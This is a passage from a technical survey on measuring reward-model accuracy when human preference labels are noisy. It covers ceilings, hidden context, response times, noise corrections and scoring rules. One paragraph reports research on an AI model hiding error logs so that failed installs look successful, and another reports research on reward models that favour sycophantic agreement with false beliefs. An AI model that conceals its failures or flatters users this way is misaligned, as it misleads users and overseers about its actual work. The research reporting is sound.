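This limit shrinks quickly as votes accumulate when q is far from one half, but it is useless for even splits, where the denominator is zero. A different limit, √(π/2m), applies there and shrinks much more slowly. The method therefore works well for photographs that nearly everyone labels alike. Ushio and colleagues show that about 50 votes per image keep the bias below 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. Preference data are less favourable, since Liu and colleagues estimated choice probabilities with preference models and found that most pairs in the PKU dataset were near one half.

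Estimates of the ceiling from three votes per pair are especially misleading. They average (1 + a)/2, where a is again the agreement rate between two labellers. With 73% agreement, that is 86.5%, although the true ceiling can't exceed 84%. The average estimate is too high at every agreement rate below 100%, because (1 + a)/2 is always above the agreement bound.

In TASTE, two separate groups of five professional designers compared images made by four AI systems, so each comparison has five votes. Zhu and colleagues report a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, based on the average share of designers in the majority. They compare it with the 61.1% accuracy of a small model trained on their data. With only five votes, the majority share overestimates the ceiling, because even coin flips would average 68.75%. If the designers' votes were independent, an average of 74.1% would imply a true ceiling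 between about 59% and 69%. If they scored the model on individual designers' votes, it was then at most about eight points below the ceiling, not thirteen as the reported figure implies.

Many preference datasets have no more votes than this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM as recent datasets with several judgments per pair, and notes that a substantial fraction of the votes are split. The votes are not always human choices between two responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to construct some of them from separate helpfulness ratings by three to five annotators. In PersonalLLM, the voters are reward models, so its splits don't measure how consistent people are.

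One remedy from Ishida and colleagues removes the bias completely, but it requires knowing which option the majority of all labellers would favour. The estimate then uses the vote share for the other option, even if that option happened to win the sample. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) takes a more practical approach for emotion labels, splitting each item's annotators into two groups. One group's votes determine the prediction and the other group's votes test it, so a chance majority in the first group doesn't inflate the measured accuracy.

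Predicting each label from the first group's majority tends to underestimate the ceiling, because a small group sometimes favours the wrong response. With one annotator in each group, the estimate is the rate at which the two agree. If 73% of labellers would choose the better response on every pair, one annotator predicts another's choice 61% of the time, and the majority of three predicts it 65% of the time. As the groups grow, this estimate rises toward 73%, while the uncorrected estimate falls toward it. Reporting both would show how much uncertainty remains.

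Replacing votes with a reward model's predicted probabilities introduces another difficulty. Ushio and colleagues show that the implied ceiling can be wrong even when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labellers choose the first response on 70% of the pairs where the model predicts 70%. If the responses appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions imply a ceiling of 50% however consistent people are. They also prove that isotonic calibration, which fits a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies, gives the right answer with enough data, but only if the predictions already rank the items correctly by probability. How well a reward model ranks them is much of what the test is meant to measure.

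### When a reward model scores above the ceiling

If a reward model scores above an estimated ceiling by more than luck can explain, the estimate may be wrong. Ushio and colleagues describe a case on CIFAR-10 in which a leading image classifier had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. The people who made the original labels had found and filtered the images largely using the full-size versions. The people who made the soft labels saw only the shrunken images and were less certain about them, so the estimate described a harder task than the one in the test.

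Preference data could go wrong in the same way if experts label the test pairs and hurried crowd workers supply the repeated votes. The estimated ceiling could then be too low, making a legitimate score look suspicious. Plugging in only a few votes makes the ceiling look too high, which can hide a suspicious score but not produce one.

Ishida and colleagues give overfitting to the test set as another explanation for scores above the ceiling. The model may have seen the test labels during training, or its developers may have tried many versions and kept the one that happened to match the most labels, including flipped ones. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* requires the researchers to look for a ceiling estimate that is too low, leaked annotations or a difference in procedure, and bars them from claiming superhuman performance.

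The reward model may also have learned labellers' habits. Suppose that on some pairs 60% of labellers pick the longer response, although they would prefer the shorter one if they read both carefully. A model that predicts the careful preference matches 40% of the labels on these pairs, while one that always picks the longer response matches 60%. If the ceiling is estimated from careful readers, the second model can exceed it even without data leakage or luck. A ceiling estimated from the same hurried labellers' votes would include the habit, so comparing the model's score with it would not reveal the problem.

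New labels can help separate these explanations. An advantage that comes from overfitting should disappear on new pairs labelled by the same kind of people. An advantage that comes from learning a habit of those labellers would remain on the new pairs, but not on pairs labelled by people who don't share the habit.

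## When the majority choice is not the true preference

With enough votes on a pair, a developer can find out which response most people choose. The calculations so far have assumed that this response has the higher latent reward. This is true under the logistic model, which gives both responses independent errors from the same distribution. The difference between the errors is then symmetric around zero, so it favours each response equally often. If the difference favours one response more often, most people can choose the response with the lower reward.

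### Why the inference needs symmetric errors

Suppose response A's utility is 1 higher than B's 60% of the time and 4 lower the other 40%. People then choose A 60% of the time. But the average utility difference (the margin) is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so B has the higher latent reward. The errors around this margin are +2 and −3, and they average zero, as the random utility model requires.

The flip probability here is 60%. A reward model that predicted the true sign would rank B first and match only 40% of choices, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The earlier result that a perfect model has the highest choice accuracy doesn't apply, because it requires a flip probability below 50% on every pair.

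Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, without some assumption about the errors, we can't infer from choice frequencies which option has the higher average utility. A choice frequency measures how often one option's utility exceeds the other's, but not by how much. If A's utility is higher by 1 in 99% of choices and B's is higher by 100 in the remaining 1%, people choose A 99% of the time even though B has the higher average utility.

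Lopsided errors can arise, for example, in a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Both have the same expected payment, so the choice depends on the person's attitude to risk, which varies evenly over a range. The person chooses the sure payment 60% of the time. However, the lottery's advantage when the person likes risk can be much larger than its disadvantage when they don't, and its average utility is higher by about 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility, and the choice frequencies would not reveal the mistake.

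### Three meanings of the true sign

The same numbers can describe a population in which everyone is consistent, with 60% of people slightly preferring A and 40% strongly preferring B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to pay for college.

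"True sign" could then mean at least three things.

| Meaning of the true sign | Better response in the example | Choices matched by a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average utility difference | B | 40% |
| The majority's preference | A | 60% |
| Each person's own preference | A for 60% of people, B for 40% | 100%, if it knows who is choosing |

Under the third meaning no label is wrong, and the disagreement is a limitation of using one score for everyone.

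Rho and Lee say that the sign of R represents "the average preference across a population of labellers", but they also define R as the log odds that people accept a response. If 60% of people accept a response shown alone, R is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even if the average utility of accepting it is 1 lower than that of rejecting it. The R that their method estimates from single responses therefore always has the majority's sign, and it has the sign of the average only if their assumption about the errors is right.

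Inconsistency in each person's choices can bring the majority choice closer to the average preference. If everyone in the example chose according to the logistic formula, people with a margin of 1 would pick B 27% of the time, and people with a margin of −4 would pick A only 2% of the time. A's share would fall from 60% to 45%, so most choices would favour B, which has the higher average utility. But if the strongly affected minority were 30% of the population, A would win 52% of choices even though the average difference would still be negative, at −0.5.

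Average utility may not be the right target either. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even with more accurate measurement, a developer would still have to decide whose preferences count and how much.

### What a reward model learns from people who differ

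Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, if every pair is compared equally often and the model is flexible enough. A response's Borda count, a term from voting theory, is its average chance of being chosen over the other responses.

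The Borda count can contradict both the average utility and the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model ranks B above A, which is counted as wrong in 60% of tests on that pair. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked A first.

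Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their theorem on artificial alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. Above 0.8, its utility is either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equals its number. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count and diverged from average utility. By their definition, an alternative at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as one at 0.4. The alternative at 0.9 loses to nearly everything half the time, and its Borda count does not depend on how large its advantage is the other half.

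They also show that the ranking follows average utility if the hidden variation is independent and identically distributed across responses, as in the logistic model. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because income affects the value of grant information far more than the value of other content. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

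"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" reports evidence of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. The paper also tests models that output a range of possible scores for each response. The text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in these scores when the two kinds of label were mixed, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. A developer can use such a drop to detect that a variable is missing, but not to identify it.

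When labellers choose among more than two responses, differences between people can cause worse errors. *RLHF and IIA* tested this with short answers by GPT-3.5 and more informative ones by GPT-4 to a question about Robert Oppenheimer. With one answer of each kind, the reward model learned the majority's preference for GPT-4. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three by GPT-4, it could score the GPT-3.5 answers higher even when a large majority preferred GPT-4. If 70% of people want an informative answer and pick one of the three at random, each of those gets about 23% of the choices while the short answer gets 30%, so the logistic model scores the short answer highest.

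Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the probability in the data that one response in each pair beats the other, without assuming a latent reward. If some set of rewards reproduces all these probabilities, Bradley–Terry training finds those rewards, given enough data. Otherwise it finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs the developer collects. In the three-response example, training mostly on A–B comparisons would put A first.

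### When people can accept more than one response

A forced choice can make disagreement look larger than it is, because someone who picks A might also be satisfied with B. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, most of them about contested social questions. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people, though not necessarily the same two for each response.

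Choosing a single winner would have hidden much of this support. The response in the third position won on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73. Some acceptable alternatives reflect different readings of a question. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence that prompts have several valid answers than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgment had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted response. The case for several valid answers therefore rests on the participants' written reasons. The study does show that the winner of a comparison is a poor guide to which responses people would reject.

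### When labellers share a mistake

Everyone may also want the same thing and misjudge which response provides it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by distinguishing the margin people would perceive after careful thought from the one that drives their choices:

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × careful margin

The default is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as coming first or looking more polished. Attention multiplies the careful margin, and is small when the relevant difference is hard to notice. Suppose A is fluent but contains a subtle error, and its careful margin is −3. If the default is 1 in A's favour and attention is 0.2, the log odds of choosing A are 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.4, so about 60% of people choose the worse response.

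Even without a default, a vote near 50–50 has two possible explanations. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" if the responses are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" if they differ in a way that people rarely notice. The choices depend only on the product of attention and margin, so a margin of 2 with an attention of 0.1 gives the same choice probabilities as a margin of 0.2 with full attention.

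A reward model can rank responses wrongly even if the majority picks the better one in every pair, because some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose essay A is better than B, and B is better than C. C is a copy of B with an obvious slip added, so 62% of people pick B over C. A is a different essay whose strengths take careful reading to see, so only 52.5% pick it over B, and the same share pick it over C. B averages about 55% of the votes across its two comparisons and A averages 52.5%, so a reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks B first.

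A developer can check for this problem by adding up the log odds of the choices around a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. If one score per response explains all the choices, the sum is zero. Xing found cyclic patterns in Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. But groups of people with different preferences can also produce cycles, so they don't prove that attention was the cause. The check also misses defaults that can be expressed as a bonus for each response, such as a constant liking for a familiar format, because one score per response can still explain the choices.

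Sometimes even a careful labeller gets the preference wrong because they can't see what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and users believe that a log without errors means success 80% of the time, so they value such a log at 0.6. Under the logistic formula, 83% of users would choose a failed installation with hidden errors over one that reported them, though both are worth −1.

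Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training in this setting rewards the assistant for how good its behaviour looks to the user. A developer who knew exactly what users believe could account for this and sometimes recover what they really value. In other cases, different sets of values would produce the same choices, so the developer still couldn't tell which set users hold.

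A third source of error is a preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when a reward model trained on unlimited data will score responses that agree with a false belief stated in the user's prompt above responses that correct it. If one set of rewards can explain the choices, the answer depends on the log odds of choosing agreement over correction, averaged over all pairs of agreeing and correcting responses.

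The average log odds can favor one kind of response even when the majority chooses the other on most pairs. Suppose an agreeing response gets 60% of the votes against each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% against an outstanding tenth. It wins nine of ten comparisons, but its average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions and scoring them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This result describes the models, not the people who labelled their training data, and some of the models may have scored agreement higher only because they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that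 the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may hold the false belief in the prompt, but they haven't tested this.

### Why more labels don't help

More labels reduce the sampling error in estimated choice probabilities, but they don't change what those probabilities measure. In the first example, 10,000 votes would place A's share between about 59% and 61%, but we still couldn't tell from them that B has the higher average utility.

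Taking a majority vote makes the label less accurate if the target is average utility and B has the higher average. A single label favours A 60% of the time, the majority of five labels 68%, and the majority of 101 about 98%. The same happens when most people choose a fluent answer because they miss its error, since the majority outvotes the few labels that happened to be right.

As with labellers' habits, a developer can't detect this problem with an ordinary test set, because its labels come from the same kind of people. The developer needs other evidence, such as labels from people who have more time or can see the full log.

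### What response times can reveal

Response time is one such kind of evidence. People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is large, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern to avoid assuming that errors are symmetric. They assume that the response time for each choice depends only on the size of the utility difference at that moment, and that larger differences always produce faster choices, but they don't need to know the exact relationship.

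Let p be the share of people who choose A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A-choosers and B-choosers who have decided by time t. A has at least as high an average utility as B if, for every t,

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

At every time t, A must have been chosen at least as often as B so far. The choices made by time t are those in which the utility difference exceeded some size v. If the condition holds, then for every v, differences larger than v favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average utility difference is the sum over all v of the gap between these two frequencies, so it can't be negative.

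In the first example, suppose the response time is 8 seconds divided by the size of the utility difference. People who choose B take 2 seconds, and people who choose A take 8. After five seconds, 40% of people have chosen B and nobody has chosen A, so the criterion doesn't confirm A. It doesn't confirm B either, because A ends with more choices. For a single pair, the criterion can only confirm the majority choice or be inconclusive. It must be inconclusive here because the response times show that people who choose B have a stronger preference than people who choose A, but not how much stronger. If the utility difference for people who choose B were 1.2 instead of 4, A would have the higher average utility.

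When errors are symmetric, the response-time criterion always confirms the right option, so an analyst who believes in the logistic model loses nothing by using the criterion. But it requires the full distribution of response times for each pair, and therefore many labels per pair. If the labels come from different people, the relationship between utility difference and speed must be the same for all of them. Independent variation in timing is harmless, but a group of fast readers who all prefer B could make the test give the wrong answer.

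Reward-learning researchers have made stronger assumptions to learn more from response times. Most use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility difference. Choices then follow the logistic formula, and larger utility differences produce faster decisions.

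*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a consequence of this model. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and place the boundaries at a distance of 1, the margin equals the average choice divided by the average response time. Response times help most on one-sided pairs. With margins of 3 and 4, people pick the better option 99.8% and almost 100% of the time, so it takes many choices to tell the two margins apart. The average response times are 0.33 and 0.25, which are much easier to distinguish.

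Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function, and their formula can fail when people differ. Suppose 60% of people have a utility difference of +1 and 40% have one of −4, and all decide by the drift-diffusion model. The average choice is then about 0.06 and the average time about 0.56, so the formula estimates a margin of +0.10, although the true average utility difference is −1.

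Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each choice by its speed before averaging. With boundaries at a distance of 1, a choice made at time 0.25 gets a weight of 3, one at time 0.5 gets 1, and one at time 1 gets about 0.15. They prove that the weighted average equals the population's average utility difference in expectation, whatever the mix of preferences, so in the example it would approach −1. The method works even if each labeller is anonymous and makes only one choice. It also doesn't require knowing the distance to the boundary, which they estimate from the response times.

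A test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. At the largest sample size, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of separate estimates for each person, compared with 0.993–0.994 for a method that used only choices. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so these data left little room for improvement. The proof also requires every labeller to have the same boundary, meaning they are all equally cautious.

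Annotators differ in speed, and long responses take longer to read, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator, and uses only the order of those times. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match a standard reward model. The paper's experiment with language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model can't always adapt to a new person's reward from choices alone, but can if it also gets response times. Its method assumes several annotators with identical preferences.

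These methods haven't been properly tested on preferences between texts because, as Echenique and colleagues note, standard datasets for language models don't record response times. Response times also wouldn't correct a mistake that labellers share. A labeller who sees a clean log and assumes the installation worked will probably choose quickly, and these methods would treat that speed as evidence of a strong preference.

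### Doubts that a latent reward exists

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether there is a true reward to recover. They argue that if the only evidence is pairwise comparisons, it isn't clear that a numerical reward exists beyond a ranking of responses. They call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". They would judge a language model by its win rate, and a reward model by how often it orders two typical responses incorrectly.

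They object only to the size of the reward. They still assume that a true order exists and measure the reward model's error against it. A stricter sceptic could reject the true order too and accept just the choice probabilities that Pukdee and colleagues describe. The true sign of a pair would then be whichever response most people choose, and the margin would be another way to express the percentage who choose it. Saying that B is better in the first example would be meaningless, because the +1 and −4 could never be observed.

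Much of the earlier analysis would still hold after this change. The flip probability would become the share of people in the minority, which can't exceed one half. The ceiling would still be the accuracy of a model that always predicts the majority. But a reward model with one score per response might be unable to reach it. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Predicting the majority on each pair would be right 67% of the time. The reward model's scores put the responses in a single ranking, which must go against at least one of these majorities, so the best possible reward model would be right only 56% of the time.

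On the strict view, a natural test of a reward model is how closely its predicted probabilities match people's choices. This test avoids claims about things nobody can observe, but it makes it harder to say that a majority was mistaken. The users who chose the installation with hidden errors would just have preferred it. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by specifying the conditions under which people choose. For example, the target could be the choice users would make after reading the full log, which a developer can measure by showing them the log.

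## Correcting the metrics or choosing another target

A developer can estimate sign accuracy from choice accuracy if the flip probabilities are known. If they aren't, the developer can pay for better labels or score the reward model on something measurable from the choices.

### One error rate for every pair

If every label has the same flip probability f, choice accuracy equals f + (1 − 2f) times sign accuracy. Solving for sign accuracy gives

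sign accuracy = (choice accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f)

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of sick people, q₁ the test's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The share who test positive is p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

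θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In a reward-model test, a correct verdict corresponds to having the disease, and a match with the observed choice corresponds to a positive result. A correct verdict matches with probability 1 − f, and a wrong verdict fails to match with the same probability, so q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − f.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the estimator for tests in which a language model marks answers. Suppose the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. The share it passes is then too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. They estimate the two error rates on a calibration set that people have also marked. In one of their examples, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 calibration items, even if the judge marks unlimited answers.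 But they treat the human marks as the truth, assuming that people agree or that some protocol settles their disagreements, and choice noise violates that assumption.

Applied to the models from the accuracy example, with the correct average f of 28.5%, the formula gives these results.

| Reward model | Choice accuracy | Corrected | True sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 71.5% | 100% | 100% |
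| A | 69.0% | 94% | 75% |
| B | 63.4% | 81% | 85% |
| C | 66.5% | 88% | 50% |

Model A still scores higher than B after a correction with one f, because the correction applies the same increasing linear function to every score and so can't change their order. It overrates A because A's mistakes are all on close pairs. When A is right, the human choice agrees with it 77% of the time, but when A is wrong, the choice disagrees with it only 55% of the time. For B, the figures are 71% and 77%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly the true accuracies, 75% for A and 85% for B, if it uses each model's own two rates, but a developer can measure those rates only on pairs whose true sign is known.

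*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates. The correction divides by a quantity called Youden's J. J is 0.32 for model A and 0.48 for model B, but the shared correction uses 0.43 for both. Any mismatch biases the comparison, and the bias grows as 1/J. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on answers from one language model and 0.38 on answers from another. Sharing the rates in the harder of the two subjects tested led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, though this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

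Researchers often have to assume constant error rates anyway. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a language model's error rates on 164 pairs of items from different reviewers, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation.

Toner and Storkey prove that uncorrected scores rank models correctly if each model's mistakes are uncorrelated with the noise. Under the same condition, the correction gives the right values, so it can be useful for reporting how good a model is, but it doesn't help in choosing between models.

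The correction is also sensitive to f. In the example, two labellers agree 64.7% of the time, which puts f between 22.8% and 35.3%. Model A's corrected accuracy is 85% when f is 22.8% and exceeds 100% when f is above 31%. Its true accuracy is 75%, below the corrected accuracy for any f in that range. Dividing by 0.43 multiplies the standard error by 2.3, so the developer needs over five times as many pairs for the same precision.

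### Correcting recall and the false positive rate

With a constant flip probability, the same formula converts choice precision into true precision. It also converts the share of responses that labellers chose into π, the share that are truly acceptable. From π and f, the developer can calculate a and b, the truly acceptable shares of chosen and rejected responses. Inverting the mixture formulas then gives

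true recall = [(1 − b) × choice recall − (1 − a) × choice false positive rate] / (a − b)

true false positive rate = [a × choice false positive rate − b × choice recall] / (a − b)

In the earlier example, 20% of responses are acceptable and labellers choose 36% of all responses. With f = 27%, the formula recovers π = 20%, which gives a = 40% and b = 8%. Correcting the measured recall of 42% and false positive rate of 17% then gives the true values of 90% and 10%.

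*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) applied a correction of this kind to a particle classifier. Many of the classifier's apparent errors were correct classifications of mislabelled particles. Training on the noisy labels had not made the classifier worse at ranking particles, so accounting for the noise mattered mainly in the evaluation.

### Correcting pair by pair

If f is known for every pair, the developer can drop the assumption that it is constant. Let "match" be 1 if the reward model agrees with the choice and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over pairs of

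(match − f) / (1 − 2f)

This correction uses the weights from Menon and colleagues' theory. The weighted score for a pair has an expected value of 1 if the model's verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score is an unbiased estimate of sign accuracy, regardless of which pairs the model gets wrong.

This correction increases the random error. On a pair with a margin of 2, a match counts as 1.16 and a mismatch as −0.16. At a margin of 0.2 they count as 5.5 and −4.5, so reversing one label changes the total by 10, compared with 1 in an uncorrected count. With 1,000 test pairs, model A's estimate has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 1.4 if the developer could see the true signs. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the developer would need about 10,000 pairs for B's 10-point lead to reach two standard errors. The developer could cap the largest weights to reduce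 the error, but that would undercount the close pairs and bring back some of the bias in A's favour.

Finding f is even harder. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that noisy labels alone generally don't reveal each item's flip rate. Under the logistic choice model, a large number of votes on each item would reveal it, but few datasets have that many.

Pan and colleagues use a small set of clean labels instead. They work with yes-or-no feedback on single responses and allow different flip rates in each direction. They train a network to predict both rates from the text, and use the predicted rates to estimate the true label from each noisy one. The training aims to make the combinations of text and estimated label resemble those in the clean set as closely as possible. They then use these rates to train a reward model, with a loss that is unbiased if the rates are correct. A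 developer could correct a test set in the same way, but any error in the predicted rates would affect the score.

If f is estimated from the margins of the reward model being tested, the corrected sign accuracy reflects the model's confidence rather than how many signs it gets right. Suppose every pair has a true margin of 1 and the model ranks 75% of them correctly, so it matches 61.6% of choices. If it is well calibrated, it gives its preferred response a 61.6% chance of being chosen, which implies that f is 38.4%. The corrected sign accuracy is then (61.6 − 38.4)/(100 − 76.8), or 100%. Any calibrated model gets a perfect score because the formula counts all its mistakes as labeller errors. An overconfident model with the same ranking that predicts 90% would get 64%.

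### More votes per pair

A majority vote is more reliable than a single label if most people prefer the better response. At a margin of 1, the majority of five labellers is wrong 12% of the time, compared with 27% for one labeller. At a margin of 0.2, five votes reduce the error only from 45% to 41%, and the majority of 101 labellers is still wrong 16% of the time.

With a fixed number of labels, collecting more votes per pair means labeling fewer pairs. The table shows the expected scores of models A and B against the majority vote when a developer divides about 15,000 labels in different ways.

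| Votes per pair | Number of pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 69.0% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| 101 | about 150 | 75.0% | 78.7% |

Model B catches up only at about 45 votes per pair. With 101 votes the order is right, but there are so few pairs that B's lead is smaller than its standard error. Single labels measure choice accuracy very precisely, but not agreement with the true sign of latent reward. If choice accuracy is the target, it is better to label many pairs once each, since repeated labels don't reduce the variation between pairs.

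The developer can save labels by collecting extra votes only on pairs where the two models disagree. If both models give the same verdict on a pair, its label cannot affect the difference between their scores. Models A and B disagree on 35% of pairs if their mistakes are unrelated. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) studies how to choose which images to relabel on a limited budget, and includes an example in which label noise reversed the ranking of two image classifiers. The first scored 46.5% and the second 45.9% against noisy validation labels, but against clean labels the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%.

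Annotators also differ in reliability, and latent-class models try to account for this. In A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene's 1979 version, each item has a hidden true class and each annotator has fixed error rates. The algorithm can start from majority votes and estimate how often each annotator departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. It needs no trusted labels, and it returns a probability for each item's true class and each annotator's error rates.

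The basic model assumes that an annotator is equally likely to err on every item of the same class. Close pairs violate this assumption. If equally reliable annotators give three labels to each pair in the example, the best-fitting f is about 23%, but the true average is 28.5%. Using the fitted value in the constant-rate correction gives model A 85% and model B 75%, which reverses their true order. More elaborate versions give each item its own difficulty, but they need enough votes to estimate it. If most annotators share a mistake, the model infers the wrong label and underestimates the reliability of the annotators who avoided the mistake.

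### Trusted labels for a sample

Another approach, called prediction-powered inference, combines a small number of trusted labels with many cheap ones. Suppose the developer establishes the true sign for a random sample of pairs, perhaps by collecting a hundred votes on each, and has single choices for all the rest. The estimate of sign accuracy is

sign accuracy on the trusted pairs + λ × (choice accuracy on the other pairs − choice accuracy on the trusted pairs)

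The difference in brackets is zero on average because both samples come from the same source. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, whatever the pattern of noise. If the trusted sample contains, by chance, pairs on which the reward model does unusually well, the difference partly corrects for this. In Fiedler's simulations, the confidence intervals of an estimator of this type contained the true difference between two models about as often as they should, while intervals based on shared error rates often missed it.

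Single choices carry little information about the true sign, so even an unlimited supply of them, used with the best λ, reduces the variance by only 9% for model A and 12% for model B. A developer with 500 trusted pairs would get about the same reduction by adding 50 to 70 more.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for training in *ABC-Align*. Unless the cheap labels track the trusted ones perfectly, the number of trusted labels sets a minimum for the random error of an unbiased training signal, however many cheap labels are added. They propose accepting some bias to reduce random error, by relying more on cheap labels when these seem accurate. This could work badly in evaluation. Choice accuracy is 6 points below sign accuracy for model A and almost 22 points below for model B, so relying more on choice accuracy would again favour the worse model.

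### Scoring predicted probabilities

A developer can instead make the choice probability itself the target. One way is to score the model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the labeller picked, which developers already minimise when they train most reward models. If labellers choose response A with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected loss is

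−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals p, so a model does best by predicting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and lower is better. Neither score needs repeated votes, because the average over single labels has the right expected value.

The best prediction, q = p, still has a log loss equal to the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.37 at a margin of 2, 0.58 at a margin of 1 and 0.69 for an even split. In the example with equal numbers of wide and close pairs, a perfect model has a log loss of 0.527, while one that always predicts 50% has 0.693. A log loss of 0.55 would therefore be close to the best possible, though it may look poor. The minimum loss is the same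 for all models tested on the same pairs, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

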